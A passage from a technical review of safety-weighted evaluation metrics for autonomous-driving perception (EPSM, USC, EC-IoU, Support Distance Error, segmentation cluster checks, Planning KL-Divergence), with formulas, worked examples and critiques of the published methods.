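These reversals are much larger than those among the nine nuScenes detectors. On the motorway, RRC found only 4% of the objects and had the lowest mAP, yet it got the highest safety score. Volk and colleagues explain that it found the most collision-relevant objects. It also had the highest precision of the three detectors on the motorway, which would raise its score regardless of how relevant the objects were.

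RRC's published rural score of 0.79 is higher than the formulas allow. Its recall there was 0.14, so the quality score that counts misses cannot exceed 0.14. The average IoU cannot exceed 1, so the mean of the two cannot exceed 0.57, and the safety factors can only lower it. Volk and colleagues attribute the high rural scores to a distant object that almost no detector found and that posed no danger. Their program therefore presumably left irrelevant objects out of the count, although their formulas include them.

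### EPSM and its worst-case formula

The group's successor metric appeared in December 2025. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, drop tracking and detection time, which they consider too closely correlated with the other components, and replace the fixed categories with continuous scales. Their main measure of criticality is time to collision (TTC), the time until two objects meet if neither changes velocity. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

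$$C_{TTC} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3(TTC - 2.5)}}$$

The curve gives a value of 0.99 for a time to collision (TTC) of 1 second, 0.5 for 2.5 seconds and 0.01 for 4 seconds. To cover near misses, the method applies the same curve to the time until the closest encounter and a similar curve, centred on 4.5 m, to the distance at that encounter, then keeps the larger value. A further calculation covers vehicles approaching from behind. An object's criticality is the largest of these values.

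Taking the larger result causes the same problem with parked cars as before. A car that the ego vehicle will pass at 3 m gets 0.99. A car on a parallel road 40 m away also gets 0.99 when it is level with the ego vehicle, because its closest encounter is happening at that moment.

Each pedestrian has a circle around them whose radius is the distance they walk in four seconds, or 5 to 6 m. Their criticality is 1 if the ego vehicle is inside the circle. The radius depends only on the pedestrian's speed, so it is zero for someone standing still in the road. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 21 m to stop, assuming half a second of processing and braking of 7 m/s², so if it starts braking only when it enters the circle, it cannot stop before reaching the pedestrian.

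Severity comes from injury statistics. For a pedestrian of age $A$ hit at $V$ km/h, the probability of a serious injury is

$$P_{KSI} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2.9893 + 0.0013V^2 + 0.0286A)}}$$

and a similar formula gives the probability of death. For a 40-year-old hit at 50 km/h, the results are 80% and 5%. Gamerdinger and colleagues convert these to a severity $I$ of at least 0.8 if death is more likely than not, 0.4 to 0.8 if a serious injury is, and less than 0.4 otherwise. The last group is worrying. At 30 km/h the same person has a 34% chance of serious injury, but the conversion treats anything below 50% as harmless to the pedestrian. For collisions between vehicles, a model fitted to US accident data uses the relative speed and direction of impact.

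The weight of an object is its criticality times its severity, $w = C \cdot I$. The object score then combines the weights $w$ and criticalities $c$ of all objects:

$$S_{obj} = 1 - \frac{16w_0 + 4w_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} w_i}{16c_0 + 4c_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} c_i}$$

The factor of 16 is supposed to make the worst miss count most. But the paper puts the objects in increasing order of weight, which would give the factor of 16 to the least important one, so the order has to be decreasing. The paper also assigns a weight to every object without mentioning whether the network detected it, which, taken literally, would give every network the same score on the same scene. The formula works only if detected objects have $w = 0$ and keep their criticality in the denominator.

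Suppose a network misses a pedestrian with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9, and detects four cars with a criticality of 0.5 each. With the weights in decreasing order, the score is 1 − 14.4/19.5, or 0.26. In the printed order, it would be 1 − 0.9/12, or 0.93, which is "very good" on the paper's five-level scale. When implementing the metric, it is worth checking first the line that orders the weights. Even with the order corrected, phantoms don't affect the object score.

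### The lane score and the joint score

A vehicle can also crash because it misjudges where its lane runs, so EPSM adds a lane score adapted from an earlier metric by the same group. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024), in *LSM*, require a network to detect the lane at least as far ahead as the vehicle needs to stop, plus 10%:

$$d_{long} = 1.1\left(v_0\,t_{delay} + \frac{v_0^2}{2a}\right)$$

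Here $v_0$ is the speed, $t_{delay}$ the processing delay and $a$ the braking deceleration. With the braking figures above, the formula gives about 23 m at 50 km/h. If the network detects a shorter stretch, the score depends on how fast the vehicle would be moving at the end of it. A remaining speed below 8.3 m/s gives a score of 0.6 to 0.8, and anything above 16.7 m/s gives 0.

The sideways check compares the centre line of the detected lane with the true one. A car 1.9 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.8 m to spare on each side, and the metric allows a deviation of up to 80% of that, or 0.64 m. Beyond this limit, the score depends on what lies next to the lane. A deviation towards oncoming traffic scores 0 when both sides drive at 50 km/h, because the impact speed would be about 28 m/s. The final lane score is the lower of the lengthwise and sideways scores, so a long detection range cannot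 make up for a lane that leads into oncoming traffic.

EPSM weakens the sideways check by averaging the deviation over all points of the lane. A detected lane that is 0.2 m off for four-fifths of its length and 2 m off for the rest has an average deviation of 0.56 m and passes. The 2024 version could catch this error because it checks for excessive deviation over a continuous stretch equal in length to the distance the vehicle covers during its processing delay.

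To join the two scores, EPSM uses a power mean, an average that leans towards the worse value:

$$S_p = 1 - \left(\frac{(1-S_{obj})^5 + (1-S_{lane})^5}{2}\right)^{1/5}$$

An object score of 0 with perfect lane detection gives a combined score of 0.13, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. A last step adjusts the result for combinations of errors. If the detected lane is wrong and an undetected object stands in it, the score drops by up to 40%, depending on the time to collision. If the lane is right and the undetected object is in the next lane, the score rises slightly, because the vehicle will probably stay clear of the object.

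Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on 4,995 frames from 159 accidents in DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated collisions. Precision averaged 0.996 and recall 0.950, but the object score averaged 0.697, the lane score 0.542 and the joint score 0.552. The lowest joint score was 0.012. In one accident, the detector missed a car approaching from the left throughout. The object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

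This demonstration shows that the metric reacts to a critical miss, but not that it can rank networks, because the detections came from a statistical model of a sensor with random errors added rather than from neural networks. A low score also could not predict a crash, because the vehicles in the dataset follow recorded paths and collide regardless of what the detector finds.

### Pedestrians who turn and drivers who brake

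Most of these weights assume constant velocity over the next few seconds, which is reasonable for a car on a clear motorway but poor for a pedestrian. Someone walking along the pavement 2 m from the ego vehicle's path has an infinite TTC. If she turns and walks into the road at 1.5 m/s, she reaches that path in 1.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 18 m.

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tests criticality metrics against new labels for 5.5 million objects from DeepAccident. TTC flagged only 3% of the critical pedestrians, with a precision of 0.99. RSS, the model behind the 2020 metric, flagged 28% with a precision of 0.61. The paper's new pedestrian metric checks whether the area a person could reach at a fast walk in any direction overlaps with the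 area the vehicle could reach. It counts pedestrians already on the road ahead as critical if they are within twice the braking distance. This metric flagged 45% with a precision of 0.96. The published F1 scores are 0.39 for RSS and 0.57 for the new metric, although the new metric's published precision and recall give 0.61.

Some of the new metric's advantage may come from the labels, which had no independent source. The researchers made them partly from older metrics, including TTC and RSS, and partly from a calculation of reachable areas much like the one in the new metric. Their random forest, a standard machine-learning method, reached an F1 score of 0.94 across all object types. That score may also be inflated, because the forest learned to reproduce these labels and the researchers chose its decision threshold on the test data.

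Ceccarelli and Montecchi's model gives high weight to almost anything that will pass within a few metres. This accounts for pedestrians who might turn, but it also makes parked cars count for much of the score. A narrower rule such as TTC ranks objects more sharply but overlooks people who are one step away from danger. A sensible compromise might use a wide area for pedestrians and cyclists and a narrow one for parked vehicles, but it would require choosing even more constants.

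Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, take another route and express each error as a physical effort. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake at each moment to avoid it, and keep the highest value. If the object keeps a constant speed, the required braking is

$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2(R - \Delta v\,t_{react})}$$

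where $R$ is the distance, $\Delta v$ the closing speed and $t_{react}$ a reaction time of 0.3 s. For the pedestrian 12 m ahead of a vehicle at 30 km/h, that comes to 3.7 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. If the detector finds her only at 6 m, it comes to 9.9 m/s², about the limit of what tyres can do on a dry road. An engineer can judge such a number without knowing how someone tuned a scale from 0 to 1.

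For phantoms, Kaul and colleagues add up the speed the vehicle would lose unnecessarily. In a nuScenes recording, a phantom about 25 m ahead lasted for 19 seconds. Its TTC never fell below 3 seconds, a common cut-off for a critical object, yet it would have slowed the vehicle by 26 km/h. The method relies on assumptions, such as how strongly other vehicles might accelerate, and it does not account for lanes or traffic rules when determining which objects the vehicle could hit. Kaul and colleagues recommend it for finding errors worth examining and warn against using it in place of closed-loop tests.

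### When one fatal miss disappears in a total

Any sum over objects can dilute a fatal miss, depending on the other objects' weights. If a network misses the pedestrian in the street scene, who has a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9, the corrected EPSM formula gives an object score of 0.13 when each parked car has a criticality of 0.05. The score is 0.48 when each car has a criticality of 0.99, the value on EPSM's own curve for a passing distance of 3 m. On EPSM's scale, 0.48 falls in a band described as "low probability of minor injuries" and rated "bad". In the 2020 metric, the same band had the same description but was rated "good".

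Volk and colleagues avoid the dilution within a frame by multiplying the whole score by the worst factor. As a result, a network scores 0 on a frame whether it has one probably fatal miss or five. Averaging over time also brings the dilution back. If 20 frames out of 1,000 score 0, the average falls by only 2%, although at ten frames per second those 20 frames could be the two seconds before a crash. An evaluator who reports a mean safety score should therefore also report the lowest-scoring frames and list each critical miss.

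In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) acknowledged that there was little evidence that finding the heavily weighted objects makes driving safer. They ran a small experiment on ten nuScenes sequences, scoring each set of detections by how far the resulting planned path deviated from the path planned with perfect perception. Removing detections with low criticality reduced the deviation, and for one lidar detector the median score fell from 22.7 to 9.0. Keeping every detection with high criticality, however low its confidence, raised the median to 27.3, because many of those detections were false. But in one scene this rule restored a nearby bus that the ordinary confidence threshold had removed, and the planned path moved closer to the one that took the bus into account.

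## Scoring where an error lies: boxes placed too far away and clusters of wrong pixels

A metric that weights objects by criticality still counts a matched object as found, even when the box leaves the object's near end uncovered. Similarly, in segmentation, five hundred wrong pixels lower the pixel accuracy by the same amount whether they run along the outlines of buildings or form one patch in the middle of the road. Several metrics therefore score where the error lies.

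### Boxes that cover the whole object

A planner copes better with a predicted box that is too near than with one that leaves part of the object exposed. *USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) bases a requirement on this difference, called Uncompromising Spatial Constraints. Seen from the vehicle, the predicted box must cover the whole object and must not lie farther away than the object does.

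To check whether the predicted box hides the object, they project the eight corners of the predicted and true boxes onto an image plane, as a pinhole camera would, and draw the smallest upright rectangle around each set of points. The predicted rectangle must enclose the true one, because the vehicle could clip the side of the object if the predicted rectangle is too narrow.

The image plane does not record depth, so a box twice as far away and twice as large in every direction produces the same rectangle as the real object. Liao and colleagues therefore also compare the boxes from above. They require the nearest point of the predicted box to be no farther from the vehicle than the nearest point of the object. If the predicted box is slightly rotated, one front corner can satisfy this rule while the other swings back and leaves part of the object uncovered, so they also require that the vehicle-facing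 sides of the two boxes do not cross.

A box passes only if it meets all of these conditions. A box placed 1 cm too far away fails, and so does one placed 3 m too far away, so the pass rate is a poor measure of how bad the failures are.

### From pass or fail to a score

To grade the failures, Liao and colleagues score each view separately. In the image plane they use intersection over ground truth (IoGT), where $P$ is the predicted rectangle and $G$ the true one:

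$$\text{IoGT} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|}$$

IoGT is the share of the true rectangle that the prediction covers. Unlike IoU, it does not fall when the prediction is too large.

In the view from above, they compare three points of each box: the nearest point and the leftmost and rightmost corners from the vehicle's viewpoint. If $g_i$ is the distance to a point of the true box and $p_i$ the distance to the corresponding point of the predicted box, the average distance ratio (ADR) is

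$$\text{ADR} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{3} \min\left(1,\, \frac{g_i}{p_i}\right)\right)^{1/3}$$

The ratio is 1 when none of the three points is too far away, and it falls as they move farther away. The 2026 article by Liao and colleagues prints "max" where this formula has "min", which must be a mistake because the article describes the ratio as levelling off at 1. With "max", a box too far away at all three points would score 1, and a box too near would score above 1. The 2024 version divides $g_i$ by the larger of the two distances, which gives the same result as "min".

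The USC score of a matched box is the product of the two:

$$\text{USC} = \text{IoGT} \times \text{ADR}$$

Suppose a car's true box is 2 m wide and reaches from 8 to 12 m ahead, and the camera's height is between the bottom and top of the box. If the detector places the box 1 m too far away, the rectangle in the image shrinks to 8/9 of its width and height, so IoGT is 0.79. The distance ratio (ADR) is about 0.89, and USC is 0.70. If the detector places the box 1 m too near, IoGT, ADR and USC are all 1. IoU is 0.60 in both cases.

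Averaging USC over the matched boxes of each class, and then over the classes, gives a figure called mAUSC. Liao and colleagues combine it with the nuScenes Detection Score:

$$\text{NDS-USC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{NDS} + \text{mAUSC}\right)$$

In a small parking simulation, this combined score followed collision rates more closely than NDS did. Suppose that every object in a test set stands where the car in the example does, and that three detectors find them all without phantoms. They get everything right except the distance:

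| Position of every box | NDS | mAUSC | NDS-USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 m too near | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 m too far | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

NDS cannot separate the last two detectors, whereas NDS-USC puts the cautious one well ahead.

Liao and colleagues scored four detectors on nuScenes objects within 20 m of the vehicle. In the nearest 10 m, the camera-based PGD had a higher mAP and NDS than FCOS3D, the detector it extends, but a lower mAUSC. The lidar-based detectors CenterPoint and SSN showed a similar reversal. From the nearest 10 m to the 10–20 m range, mAP and NDS tended to fall, but mAUSC rose. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the tolerance they built into the metric, since a rough box can still cover a distant object. The formula probably contributes too, because the distance ratio measures relative error. If the car in the example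 were 10 m farther away, the same 1 m error would give a USC of 0.85 instead of 0.70. That is reasonable for a planner with more room to react, but a higher mAUSC at long range doesn't imply smaller errors in metres.

### Boxes at the bumper

A detector that put every box right at its own vehicle's bumper would pass USC, so USC needs to be used with an accuracy score such as NDS. Under NDS's matching rule, a box at the bumper is too far from the centre of a car 30 m away to match it, so the box counts as a false detection and the car counts as missed.

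Missed objects are a more realistic worry, because USC scores only matched boxes. If the street scene contained ten cars, a detector that missed one broken down in the vehicle's path but boxed the other nine perfectly would have an mAUSC of 1. The miss would lower mAP, but mAP makes up only a quarter of NDS-USC, and a 5-point gain in mAUSC can offset a 10-point loss in mAP. Developers would do better to read mAUSC alongside a recall score, preferably weighted by criticality, than to rely on NDS-USC.

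An oversized box can also cause harm even if it does not reach the bumper. If the box around a parked car extends 1 m too far on the side facing the road, IoGT is still 1, but the vehicle may brake or swerve to avoid empty road.

### Ego-centric IoU

Because USC stops at 1, it cannot rank boxes that all satisfy the constraints. A box that is 10 cm too near gets the same score as one that is 2 m too near. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, offer a measure that penalizes every misfit but penalizes it more on the near side of the object. Each point of the true box gets a weight that depends on its distance $\rho$ from the ego vehicle, relative to the distance $\rho_G$ of the box's centre:

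$$\omega = \left(\frac{\rho_G}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The centre always has a weight of 1, nearer points weigh more and farther points less. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU) then uses weighted areas, written $|\cdot|_\omega$, wherever the true box is involved, and ordinary areas for the part of the prediction that lies outside it:

$$\text{EC-IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|_\omega}{|G|_\omega + |P| - |P \cap G|}$$

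For the car between 8 and 12 m ahead, an exponent of 2 gives the rear bumper a weight of $(10/8)^2$, or 1.56, and the front bumper a weight of $(10/12)^2$, or 0.69. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore sideways distance. The width of 2 m then cancels out, and only lengths matter. The weighted length of a stretch from $a$ to $b$ metres is

$$\int_a^b \frac{100}{x^2}\,dx = 100\left(\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{b}\right)$$

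The whole car has a weighted length of 4.17. A box placed 1 m too near, from 7 to 11 m, covers the stretch from 8 to 11 m, which has a weighted length of 3.41. It also sticks out by 1 m, so its EC-IoU is 3.41/5.17, or 0.66. A box placed 1 m too far covers the stretch from 9 to 12 m, with a weighted length of 2.78, and scores 2.78/5.17, or 0.54. Larger exponents widen the gap:

| Exponent | Box 1 m too near | Box 1 m too far |
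|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary IoU) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.35 |

An evaluator can also use EC-IoU as the matching rule. Under KITTI's limit of 0.7 for cars, a box for this car still counts as a match with ordinary IoU if it is shifted by up to 0.71 m in either direction. With EC-IoU and an exponent of 2, the limits are 0.86 m towards the vehicle and 0.58 m away from it. The difference nearly vanishes at long range. If the same car were centred 50 m ahead, a box shifted by 1 m would score 0.61 if shifted towards the vehicle and 0.59 if shifted away.

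EC-IoU reaches 1 only if the two boxes coincide, so placing every box at the bumper brings no advantage. Computing it for tilted boxes is harder, because the weighted area of a general polygon has no simple formula. Liao and colleagues approximate this area by multiplying the ordinary area by the geometric mean of the weights at the polygon's corners. In the example above, the approximation happens to give the same result as the integral. With exponents above 16, it sometimes produced scores greater than 1, which they capped at 1. The approximation is fast enough to use in training, and they also turned EC-IoU into a loss function.

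In tests of four detectors on nuScenes, trucks scored much lower on EC-IoU than on ordinary IoU. The average IoU of the matched trucks was between 0.68 and 0.75, depending on the detector, but their average EC-IoU was only 0.53 to 0.67. For cars, the two averages never differed by more than 0.04. Length probably explains part of this, since the metric's weights differ more between the two ends of a long vehicle. For a 12 m truck whose rear is 8 m away, a box placed 1 m too far away has an IoU of 0.85 and, with an exponent of 2, an EC-IoU of 0.76. A box 1 m too near would have an EC-IoU of 0.90, so the low averages suggest that the detectors often left the near ends of trucks uncovered.

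In 2026, Liao and colleagues applied EC-IoU to detectors that combine a vehicle's sensors with sensors mounted at an intersection in Garching, Germany. They counted only objects visible from the vehicle. Each cell gives the mAP in per cent with IoU as the matching rule and then with EC-IoU:

| Sensor type | Vehicle only | Vehicle and roadside |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 28.6, 31.0 | 54.1, 43.3 |
| Lidar | 57.0, 55.1 | 67.5, 55.8 |
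| Camera and lidar | 61.9, 60.9 | 71.1, 68.4 |

Adding roadside lidar to vehicle lidar raised the ordinary mAP by 10.5 points but the EC-IoU version by only 0.7. Liao and colleagues suspect that the roadside viewpoint pulls boxes slightly away from the vehicle. An engineer who looked only at the ordinary mAP would have no reason to suspect such a bias. These results all come from one intersection and one family of detectors, so other installations may not have the problem.

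### The distance to the nearest surface

Both USC and EC-IoU produce numbers without a unit. Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, measure the error in metres instead. The researchers, who worked at Waymo and Google, start from two distances that a planner needs. The longitudinal distance is how far ahead or behind the nearest part of an object is, and it determines when to brake. The lateral distance is how far to the side the nearest part is, and it determines whether the vehicle can pass. For each, the Support Distance Error (SDE) is the true distance minus the distance to the predicted outline:

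$$\text{SDE}_{lon} = d_{lon}(G) - d_{lon}(P) \qquad \text{SDE}_{lat} = d_{lat}(G) - d_{lat}(P)$$

A positive error means the predicted outline extends too far towards the vehicle's path, and a negative error means the outline leaves part of the object uncovered. For the car 8 m ahead, the longitudinal error is +1 m if the box is 1 m too near and −1 m if it is 1 m too far. The far side of the object doesn't affect the error. If the detector places the car's rear correctly but its front at 14 m instead of 12 m, the SDE is 0, although the IoU of 0.67 would fail KITTI's rule for cars.

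Standard SDE drops the sign and keeps the larger of the two errors, so unlike USC it doesn't distinguish boxes that are too far away from boxes that are too near. Deng and colleagues count a detection as correct if its SDE is below 20 cm, so a box that is 15 cm too far away passes and one that is 25 cm too near fails. They worry about protruding boxes because these can trigger sudden braking and cause a rear-end collision. A developer who cares more about uncovered objects can keep the sign and set a different limit for each direction.

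An error that is harmless now may matter a few seconds later. After the vehicle turns a corner, for example, the side of a parked car may matter more than its rear. Deng and colleagues therefore also calculate the error for later moments. They move the predicted outline according to the object's true motion and measure the outline's distance from the ego vehicle's later position. Using the true motion separates the effect of the original outline from any mistake in predicting where the object will go.

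To compare SDE with IoU, they enlarged a box around the ego vehicle by 80% and looked for overlaps between it and objects in Waymo's recordings. They ran the test once with the detector's boxes and once with the objects' real shapes, built from lidar points collected over many frames. When both runs found an overlap, the mean IoU was 0.903 and the mean SDE was 11 cm. When only one did, the mean IoU was 0.904 and the mean SDE was 16 cm. IoU therefore did not distinguish the boxes that would mislead a collision check. However, these overlaps were close passes, not crashes. The link with SDE is also unsurprising, because both it and the overlap test depend on where the object's outline lies.

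Boxes can't fit cars exactly because cars have rounded corners. Measured against the lidar shapes, even the ground-truth boxes had a mean SDE of 5.9 cm for objects within 5 m, compared with 10.7 cm for the detector's boxes. A detector that outputs perfect boxes would therefore still use up part of a 20 cm allowance. Deng and colleagues trained a second network to replace each box with a closer-fitting polygon, which reduced the error at every range.

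They also built an SDE-based average precision that weights each object by the inverse cube of its distance, so an object 5 m away counts 64 times as much as one 20 m away. PointPillars had the lowest ordinary AP of four detectors, at 0.720 against 0.797 for PV-RCNN, the next lowest. On the new score it moved ahead of PV-RCNN, with 0.817 against 0.808. The change reflects both the different matching rule and the heavy weighting of near objects, but PointPillars also beat PV-RCNN within 5 m without the weighting. Liao and colleagues object that SDE suits only lidar-based representations, whereas USC needs only ordinary 3D boxes.

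### Clusters of wrong pixels

A segmentation network labels pixels instead of drawing boxes, and nobody expects every label to be correct, so an evaluator has to decide which errors are tolerable. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) starts with how much of the scene one pixel covers. If an object 10 m tall and 50 m away fills the height of an image with 1,080 rows, each pixel covers 0.93 cm of height at that distance. A single wrong pixel therefore cannot hide anything that matters, but a dense cluster of wrong pixels can.

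Their procedure first discards errors outside a critical region that the evaluator defines. In their test, this region was the bottom centre of the image, covering 70% of the height and 60% of the width, so errors in the other 58% of the image did not count.

The procedure then tolerates some errors at the edges between objects, where even human labellers disagree. It tolerates a wrong pixel if the pixel lies on an edge in the ground truth and the network gave it a class that occurs in the 3 × 3 patch around it. A pixel on the outline of a pedestrian may therefore be labelled "road" if the road begins there, but not "sky". Cheng and colleagues allow this only if the planner keeps a large enough safety buffer around every object.

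The last step is to search for clusters among the remaining errors. A square window slides across the image, and the image counts as unsafe if wrong pixels make up at least a set share of the window at any position. The evaluator chooses the smallest window that matters, based on how large an obstacle it would cover at the longest relevant distance. With the camera described above, a window of 20 × 20 pixels covers about 19 cm at 50 m.

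It would be convenient if passing with the smallest window guaranteed a pass with every larger one. A pattern of four wrong pixels shows that it does not:

```
x . x
. . .
x . x
```

Any 2 × 2 window contains only one of the four wrong pixels, a density of 1/4. The 3 × 3 window contains all of them, a density of 4/9. With a limit of 0.4, the image passes at the smaller size and fails at the larger one. The evaluator therefore has to check every window size up to the image size, which would be slow if each size needed its own scan.

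Cheng and colleagues shorten the search by starting with the largest windows. Suppose the image has 10,000 wrong pixels and the density limit is 0.5. Even if a window of 142 × 142 pixels contained all of them, its density would be 10,000/20,164, or 0.496. No window of that size or larger can reach the limit, so the first scan uses 141 × 141. Suppose the window with the most wrong pixels in that scan has 1,000. Any smaller window fits inside one of 141 × 141, so it can't contain more than 1,000 either. In a 45 × 45 window, 1,000 wrong pixels would give a density of 1,000/2,025, or 0.494, so sizes from 45 to 140 need no scan and the next scan uses 44 × 44. If the highest count there is 200, the same calculation leads to a scan at 20 × 20. These three scans cover every size from 20 upwards. The search stops early if a scan finds a window at or above the limit.

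The published test uses two street images from Cityscapes. The network labelled 86% of the pixels correctly in the first and 84% in the second, yet the procedure classified the first as unsafe and the second as safe. This illustrates the idea, but two chosen images cannot show how often the procedure is right.

The critical region needs to be chosen with care, because a person outside it can still move into the car's path. With a camera that has a 60° field of view, the central 60% of the image reaches 2.8 m to each side at a distance of 8 m. A child standing 3.5 m to the side would be visible but outside the region, so a network could fail to label the child at all and still pass. Running at 3 m/s, the child would be in the path of a 2 m wide car after 0.8 seconds, about a tenth of a second before a car travelling at 30 km/h arrived.

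Square windows also work poorly for some objects. A missed post 8 cm wide and 50 m away would fill only 43% of a 20 × 20 window, however tall it was, so the error would pass. Cheng and colleagues point out that evaluators can use tall, narrow windows for such objects.

Their procedure treats all wrong classes alike unless the evaluator adds weights. *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* (2024) describes a contest whose main score, Safe mIoU, uses a tree of classes and penalizes an error more if the true and predicted classes are far apart in it. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist would then bring a smaller penalty than mistaking one for the road, but the penalty takes no account of where the wrong pixels lie or whether they form a cluster. The two methods could be combined by using Safe mIoU's penalties as weights in the search for clusters.

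### Missed pedestrians within braking distance

A patch of wrong pixels matters most when it hides a person close to the vehicle's path. Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues at the University of Wuppertal therefore scored whole pedestrians instead of pixels and sorted the missed ones by distance (*Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, 2021).

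Semantic segmentation complicates this because it merges people who overlap in the image. If an evaluator compares the merged patch with one person, ordinary IoU penalizes the network for the pixels that correctly cover the other. Brüggemann and colleagues leave those pixels out of the calculation and call the result fair IoU. In their illustration, a patch that covers two people almost perfectly has an ordinary IoU of 0.50 with one of them and a fair IoU of 0.99.

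They drew three zones in front of a vehicle travelling at up to 50 km/h. The smallest reaches 12.5 m ahead, their figure for emergency braking. The next reaches 25 m, for normal braking, and the largest reaches 50 m. Each larger zone includes the smaller ones. They then ran a network with a mean IoU of 83.5% on Cityscapes, among the best at the time, on 50 synthetic street images containing 893 pedestrians:

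| Area | Pedestrians | Missed completely | Fair IoU of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 893 | 244 | 659 |
| Zone up to 50 m | 305 | 15 | 125 |
| Zone up to 25 m | 95 | 1 | 12 |
| Zone up to 12.5 m | 32 | 1 | 3 |

The network missed 244 pedestrians, 27% of the total, but 229 of them were outside every zone. The most worrying miss was the one in the nearest zone. A single miss among the 32 people there is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 16%, so the test cannot establish whether the network is good at close range. That would take thousands of nearby pedestrians.

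The zones are too short to allow for any delay before braking. Stopping from 50 km/h within 12.5 m requires braking at 7.7 m/s² with no delay. With a realistic delay, the vehicle needs about 21 m, so it would also hit a pedestrian whom the network first detected at 15 m. Brüggemann and colleagues describe the zones as placeholders until someone establishes better ones. They also left out how pedestrians and the vehicle move, and they scored each image separately.

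In 2026, Kaul and colleagues found a similar pattern in real recordings. Depending on the detector, 70% to 84% of the objects missed in nuScenes would have required so little braking that the method rated them safe. The method still overstates the danger of the remaining misses, because roughly 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were off the ego vehicle's path, many of them probably in neighbouring lanes.

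### Margins that the planner must supply

If a metric ignores errors at the edge of an object, the planner must stay far enough away that those errors cannot cause a collision. For the one-pixel edges in the procedure of Cheng and colleagues, the extra distance is only about 1 cm at 50 m. A network with ragged outlines might need a tolerance of 20 or 30 pixels, and the planner would then have to add roughly 20 to 30 cm around distant objects.

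The planner may already need that space for errors in steering and in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. If the perception team forgives errors of up to 30 cm because the planner keeps a 30 cm buffer, but the planning team meant that buffer for steering errors, the vehicle has no margin when both errors occur together. An evaluator who forgives edge errors should write down how many centimetres the planner must reserve for them.

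Liao and colleagues suggest enlarging the predicted boxes to cover the ends of trucks that they miss, but larger boxes can make a passable street appear blocked. In a 2.6 m gap between two rows of parked cars, a car 1.9 m wide has 35 cm on each side. Boxes enlarged by 20 cm and a planning buffer of another 20 cm would take up 40 cm on each side, so the car would stop even though it could have driven through.

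## Scoring perception by its effect on driving

A detected box 30 cm out of place is harmless if the planner passes the object with a metre to spare, but can cause a scrape if the planner steers through a narrow gap. Metrics based on distance, speed or shape cannot reliably distinguish these cases. An evaluator can instead run a planner twice on the same recording, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and score the detector by how much the plan changes.

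### Planning KL-Divergence

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) builds such a score from a neural network that predicts where a car will go next. The network receives three map layers and five bird's-eye pictures of the surrounding objects, spread over the past two seconds. It divides the area around the car into 0.3 by 0.3 m cells, reaching 60 m ahead and 38.5 m to each side. For each quarter-second of the next four seconds, it gives every cell a probability that the car will be there. Philion and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million trajectories of cars labelled in nuScenes, so it imitates human drivers.

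To compare two such predictions, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a probability distribution $Q$ departs from another distribution $P$:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Planning KL-Divergence (PKL) adds up the divergences over the future time steps:

$$PKL(A) = \sum_{0<\Delta\le T} D_{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*_{\le t})\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s_{\le t}))\bigr)$$

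Here $p_\theta$ is the trained planner, $x$ is the ego vehicle's position, $o^*$ is the set of true objects, and $A(s)$ is the set of objects that detector $A$ finds in the sensor data $s$. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose the ego vehicle can be in only two places at a future moment, short of a crossing or past it. A pedestrian is on the crossing, and the planner assigns a probability of 90% to stopping short when it is given the true objects. If the detector misses her and the planner instead assigns 90% to driving past, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or 1.76. If the detector only misplaces her slightly and the probability of stopping falls to 80%, the divergence is 0.04.

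The derivation starts from the joint future of all road users. Philion and colleagues assume that nobody receives new information during the four seconds, so everyone moves independently. The terms for the other road users cancel, leaving only the ego vehicle's future. This makes the score easy to compute, but it leaves out cases such as a following driver who has to react when the ego vehicle brakes for an object that isn't there.

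PKL reflects several priorities without the hand-made rules that other metrics need. When Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene, the PKL score was worse if the missing vehicles were nearer or faster, whereas NDS barely changed. PKL was also more sensitive than NDS to wrong headings. In scenes where PKL and standard metrics disagreed about which errors were worse, human judges agreed with PKL 79% of the time.

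The planner is only moderately accurate. The cell it rates most probable is the right one in 19% of cases, and lies 1.27 m from the true position on average. Philion and colleagues claim only that the planner is good enough to rank detection errors sensibly.

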